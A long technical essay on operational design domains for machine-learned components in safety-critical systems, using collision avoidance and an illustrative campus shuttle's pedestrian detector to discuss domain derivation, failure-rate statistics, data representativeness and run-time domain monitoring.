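Airborne collision avoidance is a common test case in this literature, and it suits the idea of a bounded domain unusually well. In an experimental version of ACAS X, the next generation of the system that tells pilots to climb or descend, the neural network for vertical manoeuvres receives the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's climb rates, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advice. The domain sets limits on the same quantities, so a limit on relative altitude, for example, is also a limit on one of the network's inputs, and a line of code can enforce it.

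The list of conditions then bounds the inputs, as the valid range did for the fan controller. Engineers can test the whole domain on a grid, and for small networks they can use proof tools that check every point in a region at once. Apart from possible measurement errors and forgotten parameters, the domain is the input space.

A camera image depends on more than the conditions that the operational design domain lists. Let *c* be those conditions, *z* everything else about the scene, and *x* the component's input. In collision avoidance, *x* = *c*. For the shuttle's detector, *x* = *g*(*c*, *z*), where *g* describes how the light, lens and sensor turn a scene into an image. Limiting *c* does not limit *z*, so the detector must handle every image that any permitted *c* and any *z* on the campus can produce together.

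*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation when it defines a scene as a unique set of ODD parameter values together with the data from all sensors. For collision avoidance, the sensor data largely repeat the parameter values, but a camera frame contains far more than the shuttle's seven values.

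One advantage of an image's extra content is that it may make some novel data detectable that a check on the stated parameters would miss. Warm air cannot be detected from speed and altitude alone, but a frame taken into low sun on a wet road contains the glare, even if the definition has no row for it.

### How far the shuttle's domain narrows the images

The table shows what each row of the shuttle's definition determines about the frames. As before, the shuttle and its figures are illustrative.

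| Attribute | What it settles in the image | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The 2.4 km loop | Buildings, kerbs and crossings in the background | Parked vans, scaffolding, posters, fallen leaves |
| Speed up to 30 km/h | Little motion blur | Shaking on a rough patch of road |
| More than 2,000 lux at the roof | No scenes lit by headlights | Deep shade under trees, glare |
| Rain up to 7.5 mm/h | A limit on drops in the air | Drops and dirt on the lens |
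| Visibility of at least 150 m | A person 30 m away keeps at least 55% of their contrast | Low contrast between a coat and the wall behind it |
| Permitted road users | No through traffic | Clothes, posture, size, what people carry, who hides whom |
| No snow | No white ground or snowbanks | White walls and pale paving in bright sun |

Restricting the domain reduces variation in the background most. The detector sees one loop of road from one height, and the team can photograph every metre of it in several kinds of light. The background would vary much more for a car that may drive anywhere in a city.

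The definition hardly limits how people in the foreground appear. Suppose the shuttle waits at a crossing on a dry Tuesday at noon while forty students walk past. The camera takes 10 frames a second, or 600 in a minute. All seven attributes can keep the same values for the whole minute, yet the students are arranged differently in each frame. With only 12 coat colours, 12 trouser colours, 8 directions to face, 10 postures and 10 things to carry, a single student could appear in 115,200 ways, and the definition has no row for any of those choices.

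Even if everyone stood still, the frames would differ because of sensor noise. If each of the 6,220,800 values in a frame can move one step up, one step down or not at all, the number of possible frames of one motionless scene has about 3 million digits. Nearly all of them look the same to a person, and most of the differences are probably harmless. But no limit on rain or light separates the harmless differences from any that would make the detector miss someone.

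The team can narrow the images further by restating the domain in terms of the picture. The requirement to find pedestrians within 30 metres becomes a minimum size in pixels. With a 60-degree field of view across 1,920 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall at 30 metres is about 61 pixels high. If the team fitted a 100-degree lens to see cyclists coming from the side, the same child would be only about 30 pixels high. The vehicle's ODD would be the same with either lens, but the component ODD would differ, so the team cannot write the component ODD until it has chosen the camera.

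Limits on brightness, contrast and blur also belong in the component ODD, along with requirements for a clean lens and a correctly aimed camera. A program can compute brightness, contrast and blur from each frame and reject frames outside the limits. Unlike the rain limit, these range checks apply directly to the component's input. They would catch a failing camera and some glare, but they measure picture quality and don't limit what the picture shows.

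### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Writing a domain by hand is difficult partly because people forget how conditions combine. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving the domain from conditions that a system has already recorded. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as altitude or climb rate. A computer then draws a boundary that follows the points, including any bends and holes.

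Their method places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each retained record, or anchor. For a new set of conditions *x*, the affinity to anchor *i* is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

Here *k* runs over the parameters and σᵢₖ is the width of the kernel in that direction. The affinity is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The formula for membership combines all *N* anchors:

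α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The conditions *x* count as inside the domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. If two anchors give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below a threshold of 0.9. A third anchor with an affinity of 0.6 would raise it to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92 and bring the point inside. Several moderately close records can thus have the same effect as one very close record.

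The algorithm sets the kernel widths from the spacing of the data. Anchors in crowded regions get the widest kernels, which bridge the gaps to their neighbours. An anchor whose nearest neighbour in some direction is five typical gaps away gets a kernel about a twelfth as wide as the maximum in that direction, so an isolated record adds little to the domain beyond its own conditions. If the developers also have records of conditions known to be outside the domain, the algorithm shrinks nearby kernels until the affinity at each of those records drops below a chosen bound.

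To set the threshold ζ, the developers compute the affinity of some valid records that they did not use to create kernels. They then choose ζ so that a future valid record's affinity has at most, say, a 10% chance of falling below it. That guarantee holds only if future records come from the same process as these held-out records.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. The true domain was known for both parts, and they checked the derived domain against it at a million sample points per part. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true domain, compared with 79% of all the vertical points and 74% of all the horizontal ones.

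The method also rejected many points inside the domain. At the thresholds for a 10% exclusion rate, 0.9923 and 0.9861, it accepted only 59% of the valid vertical points and 46% of the valid horizontal ones. The 10% rate applies to conditions like those in the recorded flights, but the test points were spread across the whole domain, including large parts those flights never reached.

The usual simple alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records, but it can include regions that contain no records. In one test, the researchers excluded a region of the vertical domain and measured the share of its points that each method wrongly accepted. The hull accepted 54.7% and the kernel method 4.2%. When they supplied records from the region as known exclusions, the kernel method's share fell to 0.55%.

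On two-dimensional test shapes with 1,000 anchors, the method came within 0.016 of the best established technique on a combined score for precision and recall, so its main advantage is that the same records give the same domain in any order. It performed poorly with five parameters and few records. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the derived and true domains, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.029 with the default kernel widths and at most 0.591 with narrower ones. This matters for the shuttle, whose definition already has seven rows.

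Gaps in the data shift the boundary of a domain derived in this way, some inward and some outward. Missing records make the domain too small. If the shuttle's team logged the sun's height but recorded only from April to September, the derived domain would leave out the low midday sun of December. The shuttle would then stay in the depot until someone gathered winter data, which reduces service but is safe.

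Records of unsafe conditions make the domain too large. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions stay inside the domain if they are present in the data, since the method finds where records are dense, not where the system is safe. If a safety driver took the shuttle through wet-road glare on twenty afternoons and braked for pedestrians the detector had missed, those afternoons would become anchors unless someone marked them as exclusions.

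Missing parameters also make the domain too large, and more data on the same parameters would not help. If the team logged rain, light and visibility but not the sun's height or the state of the road, the glare would have the same recorded values as a harmless afternoon, and no arrangement of kernels could separate them. The glare would again be novelty data, this time in a domain computed from data instead of written by hand.

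Christensen and colleagues present the derived domain as one piece of evidence within a wider safety case and as support for expert definitions. They have not tested it on mislabelled records or on conditions that change between development and service.

For the shuttle, the method could improve the list of conditions, for instance by showing that the team has no records of heavy cloud together with moderate rain. But the detector would still receive images, and applying the method to those would require a useful measure of distance between two images. Such measures usually come from another trained network. Christensen and colleagues leave learned detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector would have its own training and assurance problem and need its own ODD.

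## Estimating the failure rate inside the domain

A component ODD states which conditions the shuttle's detector must handle, but not how often the detector will fail in service. That depends partly on how often each condition occurs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a trained model *f* as

P(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · P(x)

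The sum runs over all inputs *x*. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that *x* occurs. A network that has finished learning always gives the same output for the same input, so 1_f(x) is fixed and all the randomness comes from which inputs occur.

Nobody can say how often each kind of pedestrian image occurs in the world, so a worldwide failure rate has no definite value. The team can estimate these frequencies for a 2.4 km loop in daylight. The resulting failure rate applies only to inputs from that domain, so Pai also requires the surrounding system to keep other inputs away from the model.

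### Checking that the data are representative

EASA defines a data set as representative when its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in the intended application. It started a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find out how developers could check this. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes tests of many methods on tables, images and speech. None of the methods measured representativeness directly, and all needed expert interpretation. An objective check requires the true distribution, which developers don't know.

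The consortium also describes a trade-off between including enough examples of rare cases for a model to learn them and keeping the proportions found in service. For the shuttle, the team could add extra examples of rain to the training data and keep a separate test set with realistic proportions.

To check proportions, a team first needs a target distribution for each attribute. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources for this distribution in order of preference: field records, representative simulations, a physically reasonable assumption, and expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, the developers flag the attribute as undefined.

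Field records need some care because the shuttle's rain gauge gives the share of hours with rain, while the miss rate is per encounter with a pedestrian. If it rains for 10% of the hours and half as many people walk when it rains, only about 5% of encounters happen in rain.

The team then compares the data with the target. A common method is the chi-squared test, which sorts the data into bins and adds up the differences:

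χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose the target is 20% rain and the test data contain 21%. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.6, below the limit of 3.84 for a test with two bins at the usual 5% significance level. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, χ² is 62.5 and the data fail the test. A larger data set therefore makes the test stricter.

Stefani and colleagues ran into this problem with 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. One parameter followed its target almost exactly and still failed the test at every number of bins they tried. They replaced the test with two measures of the size of the difference. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), where *n* is the number of samples, and equals 0.025 in both rain examples. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the target share of bin *i* and qᵢ is its share in the data. This divergence grows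 quickly when the data lack cases that the target includes.

Stefani and colleagues' data on relative altitude covered 93% of the permitted range and reached 90% of the bins, but the divergence from the target distribution was 1.04, above the proposed failure limit of 0.5. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target, a bell curve based on expert judgement, spread over 2,800 feet either way. They attribute part of the mismatch to the target, since real encounters tend to occur at small altitude differences. The divergence alone does not establish whether the data or the target is wrong.

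Their values of V also look too small. For the parameter that followed its target, V = 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows imply a χ² of about 3, which would easily pass the test, yet they report a clear failure. The figures fit better if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. With 100 bins, this extra division makes V about ten times smaller. Without it, V for the range to the other aircraft would be 0.21 instead of 0.021, and its rating would drop from "excellent" to "moderate".

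Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a serious gap. Suppose rain and dim light each make up 20% of both the test data and the shuttle's service, but usually occur together in service and never in the test data. Both attributes match their targets, but the team has no results for dim, rainy afternoons.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare whole combinations instead, such as rain on an urban road at night. They also treat the field distribution as uncertain. Their method starts from a guess *y* for the share of a combination, gives it the weight of *n₀* observations, and updates it with *k* occurrences in *n* field records:

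estimated share = (n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n)

Because *n₀* ranges from 5 to 20, the estimate is an interval. If the shuttle's team guessed 10% rain and then found rain on 12 of 40 recorded days, the estimate would run from 23% to 28%. If they found rain on 120 of 400 days, it would narrow to between 29% and 30%.

They measure the gap between test data and service with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each combination of conditions' share. If the distance is 0.05, no group of conditions differs in total share by more than five percentage points. In their invented example with 32 combinations, the distance is between 0.001 and 0.005, and they interpret this to mean that the test data are highly representative.

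That result is probably too good. The example deliberately oversamples adverse weather, night and other difficult conditions, and the stated weights imply a distance of about 0.11 from the assumed field frequencies. But the example appears to reuse the test suite's 1,600 counts as the field records, so the estimated field distribution is almost a copy of the suite. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that test suites and field estimates often come from the same limited data, and leave this problem to future work.

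### What a test without failures supports

Suppose the team tests the detector on *n* independent encounters, drawn as they occur in service, and it misses nobody. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At any higher miss rate, a test of that length would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a miss. For a rate of 1 in 10 million, the team needs about 30 million encounters. If the shuttle has 500 independent encounters a day (an illustrative figure), the first test takes 60 days and the second takes 164 years.

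A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim. The detector must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. For a 90% chance, its true miss rate would have to be about 1 in 280,000.

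A team that retrains the detector on the people it missed can't reuse the same test set, because those encounters are no longer a fresh sample. The labels must also be very accurate. If annotators overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the detector tends to miss the same people, the test may show no failures even though the true miss rate is well above the target.

### Why video frames are not independent samples

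At 10 frames a second, the shuttle's camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. But if each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, those frames contain only 600 encounters. All 50 frames of one encounter show the same person in the same coat and almost the same light, so if the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

If the frames of an encounter were perfectly correlated, 30,000 frames without a miss would support a claimed miss rate no lower than 3/600, or 1 in 200. In practice, the extra frames do add some information because the person moves and the background changes, but counting encounters is the cautious choice. Encounters can also depend on each other, because the same students use the same crossing every morning and an hour of drizzle affects everyone who walks through it. The team therefore needs recordings from many days, not just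 many pedestrians.

### From system safety to component error rates

A target failure rate such as 1 in 10,000 should be derived from the safety requirements of the whole system. Conventional aviation guidance assigns failure probabilities to hardware but relies on the rigour of the development process to control software errors. Pai proposes a way to derive error rates for a learned component from a system safety objective.

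His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. The camera supplies 12 images during the approach, and the component confirms a sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them. A failure therefore takes 7 or more misses. If each image is missed independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

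P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

The formula gives 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124 and about 5 in 100,000 at p = 0.1. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, so a detector that misses one image in ten would be good enough.

To check the per-image rate, he uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between a measured average and the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

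With a tolerance ε of 0.012 and a probability δ of 0.001 that the gap exceeds it, the test requires 26,393 independent images. Checking the 2-in-10,000 objective directly, with no failures allowed, would take about 15,000 independent approaches, or 180,000 images.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that on 1 approach in 1,000, low sun makes the detector miss 90% of the images, and that it misses 9.9% on all other approaches. The average miss rate per image is still just under 10%. But nearly every approach in low sun fails, so the component misses more than 1 sign in 1,000, over five times the limit.

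Pai acknowledges that images in a sequence are correlated. He uses the formula only to set requirements, and says developers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. He also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, but the low-sun example satisfies the per-image requirement and still violates the objective. Compliance with the objective therefore has to be tested on whole approaches.

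The shuttle's team faces a similar issue if it adds a second sensor. Suppose the system may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10 million. If a radar misses 1 in 1,000, the camera could miss 1 in 10,000, and the team could test the two separately with about 33,000 encounters instead of 30 million. This works only if the two sensors fail independently. If heavy spray blinds both in 1 encounter in 100,000, the combined miss rate is at least 100 times the target.

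EASA also asks applicants to include the performance measured on the final test data in the safety assessment, so that the estimate for the whole system changes if a component falls short of its target.

### A failure rate that changes inside the domain

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in rain, a sharper contrast than in the earlier example with light rain. The average miss rate rises with the share of encounters in rain:

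- At 2% rain, it is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 3 in 10,000.
- At 20% rain, it is 0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01, or about 21 in 10,000.

The shuttle's failure rate is about seven times higher in a wet autumn than in a dry summer. If the target were 1 in 2,000, the shuttle would meet it in the summer but fail at four times the target rate in the autumn. The shuttle stays inside its domain throughout, so a check on the domain's limits would not raise an alarm.

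The average miss rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes times the gap between the miss rates in the best and worst conditions. Here that is 0.18 × 0.0099, or about 18 in 10,000, which equals the whole increase. With the same gap, even a distance of 0.005 could add 0.5 in 10,000, half of a 1-in-10,000 target. An acceptable distance therefore depends on how much the detector's miss rate varies across conditions, which a general threshold for "excellent" can't take into account.

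Pai also recognises that the miss rate may drift as the inputs change, and he wants developers to consider how long they expect the distribution to stay stable. For the shuttle, a rate based on a year of records may hold for the next year as a whole but be wrong for November.

### Results per condition and their cost

The simplest remedy is to report results for each condition separately. The team can then recalculate the average whenever the mix changes, and can see that rain is the problem. It can also set a limit on the miss rate in the worst condition. If the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 in every condition, the average is too, whatever the mix.

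Checking a worst-condition limit takes a lot of data, because a rare condition needs as many recorded encounters as a common one. If 2% of encounters happen in rain, the team would have to record 1.5 million ordinary encounters to collect 30,000 in rain, unless it sends the shuttle out specifically on wet days. The detector's failure rate in rain would also have to fall by a factor of 100, or the team would have to remove rain from the domain.

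The team could instead weight the limits by how often each condition occurs in operation and accept a higher miss rate in rare conditions. The table compares the options for an overall target of 1 in 10,000, assuming no misses during testing. The figures are illustrative.

| Approach | Encounters needed | If rain rises from 2% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One average for all weather | 30,000, about 600 of them in rain | The claim no longer applies |
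| Same limit in dry weather and rain | 30,000 dry and 30,000 in rain | The target still holds |
| Weighted limits: 1 in 20,000 dry, 1 in 400 in rain | 60,000 dry and 1,200 in rain | The bound rises to about 5 in 10,000 |

The weighted approach needs only 1,200 encounters in rain, which the team would collect anyway while recording 60,000 in dry weather, but the claim then depends on an accurate forecast of the mix. The team could use the upper end of an interval such as the 23% to 28% above, or recalculate the average every month from the rain gauge and pedestrian counts.

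The number of encounters needed grows with the number of conditions. With ten conditions, the team needs 300,000 encounters to get a separate 95% bound on each, and if the tests are independent, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds together, the team needs about 53,000 encounters per condition, or 530,000 in total. EASA also asks for performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters, although it does not ask for such a bound for each pair.

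The estimated failure rate within one condition is also an average. Rain, for example, includes light rain at noon and rain at 7 mm/h under trees, and the mix of the two can also change.

### The average and the individual pedestrian

A bounded domain makes a statistical claim about the failure rate meaningful, but a low average rate doesn't guarantee that the detector handles every input in the domain. Suppose the detector always misses a grey coat against a grey wall, and this case appears in 1 encounter in 50,000. These misses add only 0.2 in 10,000 to the average failure rate, so the detector can still meet its target of 1 in 10,000. A test of 30,000 encounters also has a 55% chance of containing no such case.

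Because the network gives the same output for the same input, it may miss a student who owns the coat and walks past the wall every morning, and miss them every time. The team could treat "grey coat, grey wall" as a separate condition and stage enough encounters to test it, but only if someone had thought of that combination.

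## Detecting that conditions have left the domain, and responding in time

The team's estimated failure rates hold only while the shuttle is inside its domain. A domain monitor measures the ODD's attributes at run time and has to report a domain exit early enough for the shuttle to reach a safe stop.

### What the monitor measures

The simplest monitor compares each reading with its limit, as the fan controller checks its temperature range. The shuttle's definition already lists the instruments. A satellite receiver supplies the position, and the rain gauge reports by radio. The monitor can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time and position, so the exclusion for low sun on a wet road needs a sensor only for the wet road.

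The monitor also has to check that its readings are valid. A rain gauge blocked by leaves reads zero, which is inside the domain. The team can compare the gauge with a weather-radar feed, require a new message every minute, and confirm that the camera is delivering new frames. The safe choice is to treat a missing or implausible reading as a domain exit.

ISO 34503, which leaves monitoring requirements out of its scope, gives developers little help with detecting and responding to exits from the domain. The standard does include a clause headed "Monitoring ODD attributes", but it is less than a page long.

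### Who takes over

A level 3 system hands over to the person in the driving seat, so it has to request the handover early enough for them to respond before it exceeds its ODD. The shuttle's passengers may be standing, looking at their phones or unable to drive, so the shuttle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, as J3016 requires at level 4.

ISO calls the driving that leads to this stopped state a minimal risk manoeuvre. For the shuttle, the condition might be "parked in a bay with the doors open", and the manoeuvre is the drive to that bay.

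Even if a monitor reports every exit promptly, the shuttle is still outside its domain for a time. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020) therefore sets the stricter goal of ensuring that the system doesn't leave its ODD at all.

### What the shuttle can observe

The seven rows of the shuttle's definition differ in how easily the vehicle can check them. The table also includes conditions mentioned earlier that have no row in the definition.

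| Source of the value | Attributes in the definition | Other relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement on board | Zone, speed, illumination | Height and direction of the sun |
| Inference by another learned component | Types of road user, snow on the road or beside it | Wet road, drops on the lens |
| Nothing on board | Rainfall, visibility, falling snow | Depth of standing water, grip on wet leaves |

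The monitor can still receive the last row's rainfall and visibility by radio, but those readings describe the weather at the gauge and the visibility sensor. A rain sensor on the windscreen would measure rain at the shuttle, but it responds to drops hitting the glass, and more drops hit the glass when the shuttle is moving than when it is parked.

Nothing measures the water depth in the flooded lane. A camera image shows a reflective surface, but the water could be a thin film or 15 centimetres deep. Robotaxis have driven into flooded streets.

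### When one learned component checks another

Suppose the team trains a second network to recognise snow on the road, wet asphalt and types of road user. The domain definition excludes horses, so a horse on the loop is a domain exit. If the second network labels the horse and rider as a cyclist, the monitor does not detect the exit.

The team limited the domain because it couldn't trust a network on arbitrary images, so using another network to check whether images are still within the limits is circular. That network has its own ODD, which also needs monitoring. If it uses the same camera and similar training images, it may also fail at the same moments as the detector. It might recognise a wet road in 95% of all frames but only half of those taken into low sun, when the shuttle most needs the answer.

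A direct measurement provides an independent value to compare with a domain limit, but a network's output has no such reference. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) therefore lists indirect ways to find errors, such as comparing different sensors, applying physical knowledge, and checking whether an object vanishes from one frame to the next.

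The circularity is less serious when the second network's task is easier than the detector's. Snow on a road fills much of the picture and stays for hours, so the monitor can combine thousands of frames before producing a result, whereas a child at 30 metres is 61 pixels high and may be in view for a few seconds. The team could also avoid the inference by putting a moisture sensor in the asphalt to detect a wet road and using gate control to keep out vehicles without permits.

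### A monitor for a drone's person detector

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have built and flown a monitor of this kind, described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). They used a drone in place of an air taxi and puppets in place of people. A camera-based detector checks the landing site for people, and the aircraft aborts the landing if the detector finds any.

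The aircraft and the detector have separate domains:

| Parameter | Aircraft | Detector | Reason for the detector's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Motion blurs the image |
| Camera angle | -45° to +45° | -10° to +10° | The angle changes how a person appears |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones, by phase of the mission | The background stays uniform |

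The team set the detector's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Each parameter has its own monitor. Others calculate the brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) and edges of each image, and compare these values with fixed limits and with the range in the training images.

The design extends run-time assurance, which the standards body ASTM has described for aircraft. Usually, a simple monitor checks the output of a complex function and switches to a recovery function when the output crosses a preset threshold. Torens and colleagues also monitor the inputs, so that the system can reject an image taken at 60 metres before anyone relies on the detector's output.

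They report that the flight tests indicate a benefit for both performance and safety. The flights took place over a single airfield in good daylight, so they are weak evidence about fading light or rain. The altitude limit also means that an aircraft descending at 1 m/s would spend the last 20 seconds of every landing below the detector's domain, and something else would have to notice a person who walks onto the site in that time.

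In further work at the centre, Torens and Gupta (2025) list lighting, rain, snow and fog among the parameters to supervise, and give a daily window from 10 am to 2 pm as an example of a constraint.

Some of these checks concern the aircraft's situation and others concern the image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that both kinds appear in the literature and that their boundaries do not always match. It classes both as ODD monitoring, and treats detectors that compare an input with the training data as a separate kind of monitor.

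### Restricting the domain after a sensor fault

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* points out that an ODD changes whenever the sensors change. A sensor fault is such a change, so the domain that developers verified may no longer apply to a vehicle with a failing camera, even in perfect weather.

Stopping after every fault would be simple but often unnecessary. In his 2018 thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Ian Colwell of the University of Waterloo proposed that the vehicle keep a copy of its ODD in software and change that copy to match the vehicle's current capabilities. As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the approach, a vehicle with a degraded subsystem, such as a sensor failure that shortens the detection range, enters a degraded operation mode. Each mode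 has a restricted operational domain, which is a subset of the full ODD.

Suppose dirt on the shuttle's lens cuts the range at which the detector reliably finds pedestrians from 30 metres to 20. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs all 20 metres to stop, so it has lost its original 10-metre margin. To restore that margin, it has to be able to stop within 10 metres. With the same one-second reaction time and 3 m/s² of braking, it can therefore travel at no more than 19 km/h. The shuttle can finish its loop at that speed and return for cleaning.

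Colwell implemented the approach on Waterloo's automated research vehicle as a proof of concept. A full deployment would need much more evidence. If five of the shuttle's subsystems can each be healthy or degraded, there are 32 combinations. Verifying a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a miss for each combination, so a team would probably verify two or three and stop the shuttle in all others.

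The effect of a fault also depends on what the vehicle is about to do. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an airport shuttle whose front lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, has failed. An analyst can't judge the danger without knowing which junctions and pedestrian crossings lie ahead and who will be using them.

Koopman and colleagues later extended the idea by proposing to divide an ODD into smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own driving behaviour, and Tonk and colleagues considered both ideas for remotely driven trains. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), Jiang and colleagues linked ODD monitoring to degraded driving in 2024, and Aniculăesei and colleagues demonstrated a controlled handover of responsibility at the system's limits in 2025.

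### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

The monitors described so far use limits that engineers wrote down. In 2022, Torfah and colleagues proposed a method for learning such limits from the behaviour of the system, which they treat as a black box. They define the ODD as the set of conditions in which using the component doesn't endanger the system, whereas J3016 defines it as the conditions the developers designed for.

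The method first runs the system under many simulated conditions. For each run, it records only the observations a real vehicle could make and whether the system went on to violate a safety requirement. It then learns a monitor, such as a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings), that predicts a violation from the observations. The method tests these predictions in new simulations and adds any run the monitor got wrong to the training data. It repeats this cycle until the monitor's error rate is low enough.

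If the simulation included the sun's position and wet roads, the shuttle's team might obtain a rule such as "exit when the road is wet and the sun is below 15 degrees" without anyone having thought of that combination. The method can't find conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as the life-size figures on the wall. Its error rate also applies only to the simulator's mix of conditions, so the rate on campus could be higher.

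Torfah and colleagues tested the method in a driving case study. In a 2023 follow-up, they combined several monitors because a single learned monitor may still have a high error rate. Their theoretical bound on the combined error falls exponentially with the number of monitors. Cluitmans applied a variation of the framework in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), choosing decision trees because they are quick to train and people can read them.

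*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) also tries to predict safety violations by the whole system, rather than wrong outputs from one component. A detector that misses a pedestrian 200 metres away has made an error, but the shuttle is not yet in danger of hitting that pedestrian.

### Linking a component's uncertainty to the conditions

A check against ODD limits gives the same result at 0 and 7.4 mm/h of rain, although an object detector may be much less reliable at 7.4. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a graded confidence score from the current ODD attributes, using a self-parking car's object detector as their example.

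The analysis begins with a hazard, such as a failure to detect an object, and traces the events that could cause it. These events show which conditions matter, including rain, fog and two that the shuttle's team overlooked, the sun's angle and a wet road surface. The causes and effects then become a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. The network also includes the completeness of the training data and the detector's own uncertainty, which is estimated by running the detector several times with parts of it randomly switched off and measuring how much the answers vary.

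At run time, the sensor readings *e* enter the network as evidence, and the confidence in a claim *q* is

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

A small invented version for the shuttle includes only rain and light. Suppose the detector is reliable with probability 0.95 in bright rain and 0.85 in dim rain, and that 40% of rainy periods are dim. If the gauge reports rain and the light sensor has failed, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. If the light sensor recovers and reports dim light, the confidence drops to 0.85. The calculation handles both a missing reading and a combination of conditions, which the shuttle's row-by-row definition doesn't.

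The result depends on the probability tables. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance normally take the initial tables from experts and refine them with data. The shuttle's team could use its measured miss rates for each condition instead.

They also refine the ODD's limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives, but the published rules look wrong. Under the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside its domain at any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. Above 56.64 km/h in heavier rain, the car is inside the domain when visibility is at most 2,615 metres and outside when visibility is better. The tree probably fitted accidental patterns in the simulated data. Engineers would need to review such rules before a monitor used them.

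### Acting before the limit

Cluitmans wants the alarm to come before conditions leave the domain, because a vehicle needs time to respond. To illustrate with the shuttle, suppose that rain is increasing by 1 mm/h every minute and that the team has verified the detector up to 7.5 mm/h.

The monitor needs one minute to detect a change. Its one-minute average lags steadily rising rain by about half a minute, and the remaining time covers the radio link and the plausibility checks. The shuttle then needs up to three minutes to reach a safe stopping place. It can brake to a halt in about four seconds, but the loop has only two bays where it can stop safely. They are 1.2 km apart, and the shuttle averages 24 km/h between them.

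The threshold has to allow for the rain that arrives during those four minutes:

threshold = 7.5 − 1 × (1 + 3) = 3.5 mm/h

If the rain reaches 3.5 mm/h at noon, the monitor detects it at 12:01, when the rain has reached 4.5. The shuttle parks at 12:04, as the rain reaches 7.5. A monitor set to 7.5 would leave the shuttle carrying passengers in rain of up to 11.5 mm/h, where the team has no evidence about the detector.

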